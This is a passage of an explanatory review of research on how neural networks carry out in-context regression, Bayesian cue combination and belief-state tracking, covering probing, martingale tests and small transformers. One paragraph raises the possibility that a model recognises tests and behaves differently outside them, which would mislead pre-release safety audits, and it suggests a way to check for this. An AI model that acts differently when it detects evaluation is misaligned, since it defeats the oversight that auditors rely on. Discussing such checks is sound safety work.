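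The researchers then trained decoders on the activations of a network that solved problems with four unknown weights. The decoders recovered Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. They were much worse at recovering quantities like Xᵀy from a control network trained on a task whose weights never changed. This is better evidence of a staged calculation than the final answers are. But gradient descent and ridge regression both use Xᵀy before reaching the weights, so the order in which the quantities appear does not favour either.

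### Reading an answer from every layer

Fu and colleagues tested the algorithms' speed instead. They trained a 12-layer transformer on noise-free problems with 20 unknown weights and up to 40 examples. They froze the network and trained a separate linear readout for each layer, which gave them 12 successive predictions for every problem. For each layer, they found the number of gradient or Newton-type steps whose errors were most similar to the layer's own.

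Layer 3 best matched two iterations of a Newton-type algorithm, layer 4 five and layer 5 eight. The number of matching iterations kept rising by about three per layer until about layer 9, after which both the network and the algorithm had nearly reached the least-squares solution. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match successive layers, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

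The final layer alone would barely have separated the two algorithms. Its errors had an alignment score of 0.994 with those of 21 Newton-type iterations and about 0.987 with those of 1,250 steps of gradient descent, where 1 is perfect alignment.

Even a perfect match at one intermediate layer might not separate the two methods. In the worked example, k Newton-type iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent. The spacing of successive estimates distinguishes them, because the Newton-type method jumps from the estimate after 2 gradient steps to those after 4, 8 and 16, while gradient descent passes through every estimate in turn. Fu and colleagues started their Newton-type method from a different M, so this exact correspondence does not apply to their data.

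Another test used badly conditioned inputs, with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, far more than a 12-layer transformer could carry out at one step per layer. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton-type iterations. The high- and low-variance directions changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could not have learned a fixed correction for them.

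This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one or even several steps per layer. It does not single out the Newton-type method, because Fu and colleagues found that BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also kept pace with the layers. They claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. Like other decoders, the readouts may also recover information that later layers do not use.

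The dispute is also partly about what counts as gradient descent. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) notes that von Oswald and colleagues had already found that several attention layers can correct for curvature, which improves on plain gradient descent. Fu and colleagues report that, after the first version of their paper appeared, Max Vladymyrov and others found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges at second-order rates. How fast such a method converges, which the layer-by-layer comparison can measure, matters more than whether it counts as gradient descent.

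### Mistakes that identify an algorithm

Fu and colleagues also trained a 10-layer LSTM on the same problems, and its average error was similar to that of five Newton-type iterations. They then tested the two methods on inputs that had already appeared among the examples. The LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, whereas the Newton-type iterations were equally accurate on both.

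Like the LSTM, online gradient descent is biased towards recent examples, because it adjusts the weights to fit each new example exactly and so partly undoes earlier adjustments. The LSTM's errors had a similarity of 0.954 with those of online gradient descent and 0.920 with those of the Newton-type method. For the transformer, the figures were 0.806 and 0.991. The LSTM's predictions also did not improve from layer to layer, which is evidence against it using any method that refines its answer with depth.

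In this case, two systems had the same average error but made different mistakes, and those mistakes ruled out an algorithm that the average error alone could not rule out. A network that solved every problem exactly would not have provided this evidence. Behaviour can separate algorithms when the calculation is unfinished, when an algorithm would be too slow to reach the observed accuracy, or when its errors have a recognisable pattern.

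Researchers can also provoke errors deliberately with adversarial attacks, which make small changes to the examples, chosen to cause a large error in the prediction. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 study of in-context linear regression in which such attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and between transformers trained from different random starting points. If two systems computed the same function, any attack on one would work equally well on the other. The networks therefore differ from the classical algorithms, and from each other, on some inputs close to ordinary ones.

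### Small networks whose weights researchers can read

In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to analyse in full, a single layer of ordinary softmax attention, from random starting weights. Attention layers usually contain several *heads*, each of which compares positions in its own way. With two or more heads, training consistently produced the same arrangement. Some heads gave more weight to examples that resembled the new input, others to examples that did not, and the network in effect subtracted one group's output from the other's.

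This arrangement approximates one step of gradient descent. Suppose the first head gives example j a share proportional to exp(c xⱼ·x). If c is small, the share is about

(1/n)[1 + c(xⱼ − x̄)·x],

where x̄ is the average input. The second head uses −c in place of c. When the network subtracts the second head's weighted average of the outputs from the first's, the constant parts cancel, leaving

(2c/n) Σ yⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)·x.

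This is the prediction after one gradient step from w = 0, except that the average is subtracted from the inputs. A network with one head cannot cancel the constant part. It learned instead to average the examples' outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs were to the new input, and its predictions were worse.

Because He and colleagues could compare the trained weights directly with the formula, their evidence for gradient descent is much stronger than a match between outputs. It does not conflict with the results of Fu and colleagues, since a one-layer network cannot run many iterations.

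He and colleagues also trained networks on inputs that varied more in some directions than in others, with the same pattern in every sequence. The networks learned preconditioned gradient descent. In the worked example, a preconditioner could multiply the step in the flat direction by 100 and solve the problem at once. Badly conditioned inputs therefore don't rule out gradient descent if the flat directions are always the same, which is why the random directions in the earlier experiment mattered.

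Katsuyuki Hagiwara looked for a direct solution in an even smaller network, with two layers and four numbers at each position. Its task was to fit a straight line to 50 points. If V is the variance of the inputs and C their covariance with the outputs, the least-squares prediction at u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄).

In Hagiwara's construction, the first layer subtracts the averages and the second divides by V. Just before the division, the four numbers at a position are V, c, −c and −V, where c is tiny and proportional to C. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2, so layer normalization turns c into √2·c/V.

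To check whether trained networks did this, Hagiwara measured the correlation between 1/V and the reciprocal of the standard deviation that the second layer divides by. The average squared error was low in all ten training runs (0.0006 to 0.0027), but the correlation ranged from −0.005 to 0.93 and exceeded 0.9 in only two. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51, so it probably reached its answers in some other way.

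Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, repeated the experiment with the new input separated from the examples. Errors were generally much lower, but the correlations still varied. One network had an error of 0.00011 and a correlation of 0.99, while another had an error of 0.000095 and a correlation of 0.35. Networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy can therefore calculate the answer differently.

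The most accurate network in the second experiment had a correlation of 0.97 and an error of 0.000058. Four steps of gradient descent, with the best of five step sizes, had an error of 0.000061. These errors are too close to separate a direct solution from gradient descent on their own. Hagiwara argues that two layers are probably too few to run enough gradient steps, and the correlation separately supports division. The result may not hold under ordinary training, because the networks were trained on the least-squares answers themselves, with a penalty that favoured weights near zero.

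The inputs in these experiments nearly always had a variance close to 1, where a few gradient steps work well. A researcher could test the network on inputs with a variance of 0.1. Gradient descent with a step size suited to a variance of 1 would leave 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the initial error in the slope after four steps, while a direct solution would leave none. A network that matched the direct solution would be very unlikely to be running those four steps, but one that didn't might still divide by V on familiar inputs.

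### Why the results may not carry over to language models

All of these networks were trained only on regression. Damai Dai and colleagues (2023) compared language models that learn from examples in a prompt with models fine-tuned on examples by gradient descent, and concluded that the two behave similarly. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi argued in *Do pretrained transformers really learn in-context by gradient descent?* (2023) that real-world language models do not learn from a prompt by gradient descent.

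The regression evidence cannot settle that disagreement. The constructions use hand-chosen weights, and the trained networks were optimised directly to solve regression problems. A language model trains on text, where predicting the next word rarely requires anything like least squares.

One simple test is to change the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient, Newton-type and direct methods all give the same final answer in any order, because they depend only on sums over the examples. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which the order of the examples in a prompt affected a language model's results. A model that is sensitive to order cannot be running any of these three methods exactly, but it could be running an online method, since those also depend on order.

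## What do these tests show about large language models?

Researchers can calculate the ideal observer's predictions for a coin or regression task because they wrote the program that generates the training data. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of text and images that a large language model trains on, so nobody can calculate the predictions that would minimize its training loss. Researchers instead invent a small task, calculate the ideal observer's predictions, and compare them with those of a trained language model.

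In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) defend this use of optimality as a benchmark for a model's function, in Marr's sense. They start from the training objective, which people specify exactly even though they don't understand the resulting model. Predicting text well requires implicit inferences about the events the text describes, and Bayesian models give the best solutions to such problems. The comparison is useful even if a model only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because its departures from the ideal show which behaviour a theory of its algorithm must explain.

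An ideal observer's answers can depend heavily on its assumed prior. In one of their examples, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The number 30 is more common in text. Suppose that a model's internal count fits 29 and 30 equally well, and that "30" appears four times as often in its training data. An observer with that prior gives 30 a probability of 80% and answers "30" whether the list has 29 or 30 letters. This is the best guess if the two lengths are as common in the test as the two numbers are in text, but a poor one if the experimenter has made both lengths equally common.

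### Where the noise comes from

To apply the cue-combination formula, an experimenter must measure how noisy each source of information is. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, may make errors because the experimenter blurred the image. The image encoder, which turns pixels into activations, may also lose detail, although it loses the same detail every time it receives the same image. Finally, the model may choose its output tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls this randomness, and at a temperature of 0 the model always chooses the most probable token.

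Random sampling can make a model look inefficient even if it combines its internal estimates perfectly. Suppose that a model's estimate from text has an error variance of 1, its estimate from an image has a variance of 4, and sampling adds 2 to the variance of every answer. The ideal weight on the text is 0.8. But an experimenter who sees only the answers will measure variances of 3 and 6, calculate an ideal weight of 0.67, and expect the combined answers to have a variance of 2. If the model combined its estimates perfectly, its answers would have a variance of 2.8, with 0.8 from the combined estimate and 2 from sampling. The model would therefore seem to rely too much on text and to waste information.

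### Estimating lengths and distances

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine models on four tasks. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. In the first three tasks, the models received text, an image or both. Each prompt also included earlier trials and the model's own answers to them.

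Like people, some models gave answers biased towards the middle of the range. A Bayesian observer with a fixed prior would do the same, but so would a simple linear rule, like the machine that halves a reading and adds 10. Ma and colleagues compared such linear rules with Bayesian observers, including one that updates its estimate after every trial. They recognized that a good fit under constant conditions would not be enough to identify the algorithm.

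They therefore changed the conditions without retraining the models. They blurred the images by a constant or gradually increasing amount, lengthened the history of earlier trials, stated the range of previous values, or told the models that the data were noisy. Each of these changes should make an ideal observer rely more on its prior. A model gained a point each time its fitted weight on the prior rose or stayed the same, and lost one each time the weight fell. It got no point if it relied almost entirely on the prior instead of the stimulus.

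More accurate models generally scored higher, but the test is lenient because the score ignores the size of each change, and a model whose weight never changed could get the maximum score. One prompt also included the instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a change after that prompt is poor evidence of a spontaneous strategy.

For cue combination, Ma and colleagues derived the ideal weights from the variance of each model's answers to text alone and images alone. A second version used the true values to correct consistent biases and allowed for errors that the two sources share. Shared errors matter because the same network processes both sources. If the text and image errors have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the ideal weight on the text is 1, compared with 0.8 if the errors were uncorrelated. The alternative rules were equal weighting and a weighted average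 with a fitted weight.

GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was among the most accurate overall but combined the sources inefficiently. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. If those errors are independent, the image should receive a weight of only about 0.25%. A weight of 10% would raise the error from 0.01 to about 0.022. That would still count as excellent on an accuracy benchmark, but ignoring the image would cut the error by more than half. GPT-5 Mini was the only model whose step-by-step reasoning the researchers could not switch off, which probably explains its unusually good performance on text.

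Meta's Llama-4 Maverick had a lower error than the ideal combination, which is ideal only among weighted averages of the two single-source answers. The model therefore probably uses the inputs in some other way. A flexible nonlinear method also predicted its combined answers better than any weighted average did. Random sampling probably doesn't explain the lower error, because it makes the ideal combination harder to beat, as in the earlier example.

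### Weighing a sentence against an image

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, removed the randomness by setting the temperature to 0. They gave six open vision-language models an image of a blurred marker on a ruled line and a sentence that stated the marker's position, either exactly or as a range. They also varied the reliability of both sources, using six levels of visual noise and six levels of precision in the sentence, for 36 combinations.

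Xie and Alanwar measured each model's errors with one source at a time, using 200 trials per level, and derived the ideal weights from those errors. They then gave each model both sources, which disagreed by up to a tenth of the line's length, and estimated how much weight it put on the image. In the table, a slope of 1 means this weight rose as fast as the ideal weight, and a slope of 0 means it did not change with reliability.

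| Model | Slope, treating the range as a bell curve | Slope, treating all positions in the range as equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Two models look almost ideal in the middle column but not in the last one, which uses the more accurate likelihood. Suppose the sentence puts the marker between 0.40 and 0.60, and the estimate from the image is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The bell-curve version of the ideal observer takes a weighted average of the image estimate and the middle of the range and answers 0.63, which is outside the range. An ideal observer that treats the range as a strict limit answers 0.59. Whether a model seems optimal can therefore depend on the choice of likelihood.

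All six models shifted towards the more reliable source without retraining. Removing the instruction to combine the sources left slopes of 0.21 to 0.71 in the five models tested, so the instruction alone does not explain the result. But between 39% and 78% of answers exactly copied the middle of the stated range. An average weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest. The average weight can hide this switching, as it can for the person who alternates between touch and sight. Xie and Alanwar did not fit a copying rule or any other rival algorithm to the answers.

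Xie and Alanwar also tried to measure a model's prior instead of assuming one. They recoloured objects in photographs, such as a purple banana, and asked what colour the object was, with or without naming it. Naming an object that has a usual colour made the models slightly less likely to report the colour shown, by 4 to 9 percentage points on clean images. They then built a Bayesian prediction from each model's answers about the usual colour and about the unnamed object. For objects with no usual colour, where the prior should not matter, this prediction was wrong by up to 32 percentage points, so they did not compare the models with an ideal observer on this task.

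A model's training can also determine whether it uses a source at all. Xie and Alanwar gave the robot-control model OpenVLA-OFT instructions that conflicted with the task it had learned for a scene. The model followed the new instruction 97% of the time in scenes that had been used for ten different tasks in training, but at most 1% of the time in scenes whose layout had always identified the task, although the instruction was just as clear. Another robot-control model, π0.5, followed the instruction 28% of the time in the second kind of scene, so the result depends on how the model was trained as well as on the data.

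### Adding up conflicting evidence

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) studied choices between two answers instead of numerical estimates. In each of 2,765 examples, a passage supported one answer and an image supported another. For instance, the passage might describe a grey sky while the image showed a blue one. The researchers blurred the images and replaced words in the passages, at six levels each. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from four open models, so random sampling did not affect the results.

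They measured a model's preference as the log odds of the text's answer against the image's answer. Let π be this preference when the model receives only the question, e_T the change when it also receives the passage, and e_V the change when it receives the image instead. The predicted preference with both sources is

π + β_T e_T + β_V e_V.

If the passage and the image are independent evidence, Bayes' rule requires both weights, β_T and β_V, to be 1. Barua and colleagues instead fitted the weights to each model's answers on each of three datasets, using examples with at most one degraded source. They then tested the predictions on new examples in which both sources were degraded. The table shows the share of variance in the preferences that each rule explained.

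| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 61% | 45% | 47% | 59% |
| Add the evidence with both weights at 1 | 72% | 48% | 50% | 63% |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 85% | 80% | 69% | 86% |

Of the three rules, only the one with both weights at 1 follows from Bayes' rule, and it did much worse than the one with fitted weights. Barua and colleagues therefore do not claim that the models are optimal. Predictions hardly improved with a more flexible linear rule or with a rule that let the effect of each source depend on the other. They also hardly improved with a random forest, a nonlinear method tested separately.

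The fitted weights also transferred to new kinds of degradation. Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring images, and used passages that gave weaker support for an answer instead of scrambled ones. The old weights predicted the models' preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones. However, the researchers remeasured the effect of each degraded source before making these predictions. The test shows that the weights are stable, but not that the models can estimate how reliable a new kind of image is.

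Separating the strength of evidence from the weight a model gives it helps explain why models often seem to rely too much on text. On one dataset of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text a weight of 0.48 and images 0.71. But on average the clean passages shifted its log odds by 4.8, and the images shifted them by 1.7 in the opposite direction. A passage usually states its answer, whereas a model has to interpret an image. With these averages, the formula gives the text's answer a probability of about 73%, despite the higher weight on images.

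The evidence may combine additively for a simpler reason. The log odds between two next tokens are a weighted sum of the activations in a model's last layer. If the passage and the image each shift those activations by an amount that hardly depends on the other, their effects on the log odds will add, even if the model represents no probabilities except those of its next token.

### The martingale test

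Researchers can also test for Bayesian prediction without choosing a prior. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 6/34 chance of heads. If it lands heads, the following prediction will be 7/35, and if it lands tails, 6/35. The average of these two predictions, weighted by their probabilities, is

(6/34)(7/35) + (28/34)(6/35) = 6/34,

the same as the current prediction. A sequence of predictions whose expected next value always equals its current value is a *martingale*. An observer that predicts this way cannot expect to change its mind, on average, by imagining more data.

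In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for a property shared by every Bayesian predictor that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. Given the data so far, such a predictor assigns an outcome the same probability one step ahead as any number of steps ahead. They give the example of a company that uses a language model to fill in the results of patients missing from a drug trial. If the model lacks this property, its forecast for a patient may depend on how many imaginary patients it has already generated.

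A clear failure rules out every exact Bayesian observer that treats the data as exchangeable, whatever its prior. Passing the test is much weaker evidence. For example, suppose a predictor moves its forecast 10% of the way towards 1 after each head and 10% of the way towards 0 after each tail. Its forecasts are a martingale, so it passes the test, even though they depend on the order of the tosses. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.495 after a head and then a tail, but 0.505 after a tail and then a head. The table of coin-toss predictions would also pass for sequences within its range.

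A failure does not rule out every Bayesian observer either. An observer that assumes the coin may be secretly replaced would expect its forecasts to drift back towards 50%, so it would fail the test even though it reasons correctly from that assumption. A language model's predictions might implicitly reflect a similar assumption, because the model is trained on text, where order usually matters.

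Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model a sequence of outcomes, had it generate many continuations, and compared these with continuations from a Bayesian model. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more. With normally distributed numbers, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian model in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients.

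Long continuations are a harsh test, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The failures over short continuations are therefore better evidence against even approximate Bayesian prediction. These models are now old, so the results are not evidence about current ones.

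In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail such tests, but examine how much the failures worsen the models' predictions. Suppose the ideal prediction is 50%, and a model gives 60% when the examples come in one order and 40% in another. The model is not an exact Bayesian observer, but the expected loss of each prediction is only 0.029 bits above the ideal. Averaging the two predictions would remove this excess. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected loss is always the sum of a part due to using a single order and a part that remains after averaging.

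After 256 random binary symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the models' predictions to avoid extreme losses. The extra losses are small, but a model that predicts 58% when the ideal is 50% has an extra loss of 0.020 bits, and that is a noticeable error after so much data.

Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a predictor that uses raw frequencies. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictions, especially after few examples. Short sequences distinguish the two predictors best, because their predictions soon become almost identical. After 256 symbols of which 30% are ones, Laplace's rule and the raw frequency differ by only about 0.00001 bits, far less than either model's distance from the ideal. The reply therefore supports the claim that the models predict nearly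 as well as a Bayesian observer, but the original finding is still evidence against the claim that they are Bayesian observers.

Other researchers have adapted the test to data whose order matters. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief changes as it reasons. A Bayesian reasoner's initial belief should not predict the change, because only new evidence should cause one. If beliefs that start high tend to rise and those that start low tend to fall, the model is entrenching its initial view. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to the sequence of answers a model generates to one question, without assuming the answers are exchangeable.

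### Behaviour outside the test

Ku and colleagues distinguish a model's competence (its underlying ability) from its performance in a particular test. Small details of a test can have large effects on performance. Barua and colleagues found that Gemma3-4B gave almost no probability to either candidate answer, partly because it tended to capitalize answers differently. When they began its reply with "The answer is", the typical combined probability of the tokens that distinguish the candidates rose from about 0.00000003 to 0.6. Without that correction, they might have mistaken an effect of formatting for a preference between text and images.

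A model may also recognize a test and behave differently outside it. The UK AI Security Institute argues in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on oversight, which includes auditing models for worrying tendencies before their release. Such an audit would mislead if a model behaved well only because it recognized the test. Models could also recognize cue-conflict experiments, since users rarely ask a model to locate a blurred dot using a deliberately inaccurate sentence. Researchers could check for this by hiding the same conflict in a routine task, such as reading a value from a chart whose caption disagrees with it, and comparing how much weight the model gives each cue in the two settings.

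## What must any network that matches the ideal contain?

A network's behaviour can show what information it must keep, though behaviour alone rarely reveals which steps it takes. Suppose two histories call for different predictions, either now or after the same further observations. A system that carries only a running state from one step to the next must be in different states after the two histories, or it will get at least one prediction wrong. This is the strongest inference anyone can draw from a network's behaviour to its internals, but it doesn't apply to every network design, and it doesn't show how the network stores or uses the information.

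### Histories that a running state must keep apart

With a uniform prior, the ideal prediction for a coin is 1/2 both before any tosses and after one head in two tosses. Suppose a network is in the same state in both cases. Its next state depends only on its current state and the next toss, so if that toss lands heads, the network will again be in the same state in both cases and must make the same prediction. But Laplace's rule now gives 2/3 for one head in one toss and 3/5 for two heads in three, so the network can't match the ideal in both cases.

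The same reasoning applies to any two different pairs of tallies. If both give the same prediction, they must come from sequences of different lengths, and another head will move the prediction more for the shorter sequence. A network that keeps making ideal predictions therefore needs a separate state for every pair of tallies, or 561 states by the thirty-second toss. The grid, the counter and the table from the first section all meet this requirement, so it can't be used to choose between them.

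The conclusion is weaker for a network that is only nearly ideal. If a network merged the two histories in the example and predicted 0.633 after the extra head, its expected loss on that prediction would be about 0.0035 bits above the ideal after either history. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves an approximate version of the argument for agents with memory, showing that merging histories with different predicted futures always reduces performance. If the reduction is tiny, a good average score is weak evidence that the network distinguishes those histories.

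### Why transformers can escape the argument

An LSTM processes each input once and has to carry forward whatever it will need later, whereas a transformer can attend to the whole sequence at every position. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that the transformer therefore has no inherent pressure to compress the past into a single summary.

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The Belief State Transformer*. Every sequence is either ACA or BCB, with equal probability. The second letter is always C, so a transformer can predict perfectly even if its activations just before the output are the same after A as after B. When it reaches the C, it can look back at the first letter to predict the third. An LSTM can't look back, so if its state were the same after A and B, it couldn't tell which letter comes third.

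In this example, the transformer's lowest layers still distinguish A from B at the first position, because the inputs differ. But if the sequences were ACCA and BCCB, no layer at the second position would have to encode any information about the first letter, since attention at the third position can read it directly from the first position.

Training a network to predict several future symbols does not close this loophole if it predicts each one separately. Hu and colleagues use the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, all equally common. After either D or S, each of the two remaining letters is equally likely to be A or B. The first letter determines only whether those two letters match, and training on separate predictions doesn't reward the network for representing whether they do. Hu and colleagues therefore propose a design that also learns to predict the symbol just before a given ending.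 They prove that an ideal version must keep everything relevant to the rest of the sequence. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) pursues the same goal by training a transformer to predict its own next activations.

### Comparing an LSTM's states with the ideal observer's

The argument does apply to LSTMs, and Mikulik and colleagues examined what their states contain. They trained small LSTMs on ten prediction tasks, including coin tossing, and on four bandit tasks, with ten networks per task and 20 steps per sequence. The ideal observer for each task needs to remember only a few numbers, such as the counts of heads and tails for a coin.

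Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if each state of the second corresponds to a state of the first, the same inputs always lead to corresponding states, and the outputs agree. They tested this approximately by training small networks to translate LSTM states into the ideal observer's numbers and back, then checking the translations on 500 new sequences.

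Translating from the LSTM's states to the ideal observer's worked very well, but in the other direction, the LSTM's outputs from the translated states were sometimes noticeably wrong. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs store more information than they need. For example, the coin-flip sequences HTH and THH have the same tallies, so the ideal observer is in the same state after each, but an LSTM may be in two different states. The translation would then fail because it can't map one ideal observer state to two LSTM states. This extra memory is consistent with the state-distinction argument, which only sets a minimum on what a network must distinguish.

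An accurate translation from a network's states to the ideal observer's doesn't by itself show that the network learned anything. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often translated about as accurately as those of trained ones. A large network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every history, so a decoder can recover the tallies even if the network is untrained. Training also doesn't explain why the states vary in so few directions. For coins, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance in the LSTM's states before training and 94% afterwards.

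Trained networks do stand out when the test includes their predictions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a network predicts almost ideally and a decoder can recover the tallies from its state, ideal predictions calculated from those tallies must agree with the network's own. The reverse translation is a harder test because it runs the LSTM's own output stage on an artificial state. The errors appeared in this test, and some may have arisen because Mikulik and colleagues set every direction outside the translation to its average value when they built the artificial states.

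### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in transformers, where the argument doesn't guarantee they exist. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they trained four-layer transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, then used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's belief state from the activations.

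One of the processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state is three probabilities that sum to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The belief states that Mess3 can produce form a fractal in this triangle. The regression found a projection of the last layer's 64 activations onto a plane that closely reproduced the fractal.

Several controls support the result. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it isn't just an effect of random weights. It also appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

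Testing a network on Mess3 can't show whether it keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. In the version used, the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the hidden state that favours A. The belief state can be calculated from the three predicted probabilities, so every accurate predictor contains it. The result is still informative about how the network represents the belief state. A transformer's last step produces the logarithms of its predicted probabilities, up to a constant, so it can predict accurately without laying out the probabilities themselves linearly.

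The other process provides a better test. It produces blocks of three bits, in which the first two are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows where the blocks begin, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But if the second bit is 1, the third must be 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1. The process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit.

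Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variance in the measured distances, while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%. The network evidently kept information that it would need only later.

No single layer contained the full set of belief states, though. They appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers, which also gave the regression several times as many inputs. As in the example of ACA and BCB, the last layer can discard whatever the next prediction doesn't require. Shai and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that an optimal transformer must hold all the relevant information somewhere across its layers at each position. The example of ACCA and BCCB is an exception.

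*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) later reported that trained networks preserve the similarities between belief states whatever their architecture. But good predictions don't require a linear layout, since Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

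### How attention changes the calculation

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks carry out Bayesian updates. A single attention layer can't run the step-by-step forward algorithm, because it sums information from all the earlier positions at once.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer could do instead. It could start from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, π, and add a separate correction for each symbol, ignoring all the others:

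π + Σₙ [p(current state | symbol n places back) − π].

In Mess3, the process moves to each of the other two hidden states with probability x. The correction for a symbol n places back is then (1 − 3x)ⁿ times as large as it would be for the latest symbol.

Suppose x is 0.15 and each hidden state produces its favoured symbol 60% of the time. One A raises the probability of the matching state from 0.33 to 0.60. After two As, the sum of corrections gives 0.75 and the exact answer is 0.73. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93, while the exact answer approaches 0.82. For some other settings the sum exceeds 1, so it isn't a probability. The transformer needs a further step to correct the sum.

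Piotrowski and colleagues found both steps in one-layer transformers. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that closely matched the sum of corrections and differed visibly from the fractal of belief states. The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transformed this pattern into the belief-state fractal. The attention weights shrank with distance as the formula predicts and hardly depended on which symbols had appeared.

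The formula also predicts when transformers with one attention head will perform worse. If x is greater than 1/3, the process is more likely to move to a given other state than to stay where it is, so a symbol one place back counts as evidence against the state that favours it. The corrections then alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. They did perform worse in these cases, and a second head fixed this by handling the negative corrections.

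This is good evidence that these networks reach nearly the right belief states without running the forward algorithm. Decoding the final activations alone would not have revealed the difference. But the explanation is incomplete even for this small system. The input vectors at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction, and the researchers don't know why. The match was also looser when the hidden states produced their favoured symbols less than 20% or more than 60% of the time. Deeper networks could combine their layers in other ways.

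### Decodable information and used information

Information is *decodable* if a separate program can recover it from a network's activations. It is *used* if changing it inside the network would change what the network does. Suppose a network keeps two tallies of coin tosses and also records whether the first toss was heads. A decoder could read that record perfectly, but the network predicts from the tallies, so reversing the record would not change its predictions. Conversely, the hand-built transformer must use information about earlier bits that a linear decoder for belief states would largely miss.

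Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied this distinction in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes themselves, so those were unlikely to be in the training data. Once a language model's predictions had settled, linear decoders at the best layer explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the belief states, depending on the model and the process.

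Such high figures can be misleading, because a model that simply remembers a few recent letters can produce them too. Shuffled and random belief states gave values close to zero. In a tougher control, Balcells and colleagues gave the models sequences in which the letters were independent, or depended only on the letter before. They then tried to decode the belief state that an ideal observer of the original process would infer from the last few letters. This still worked surprisingly well for three of the four families of processes.

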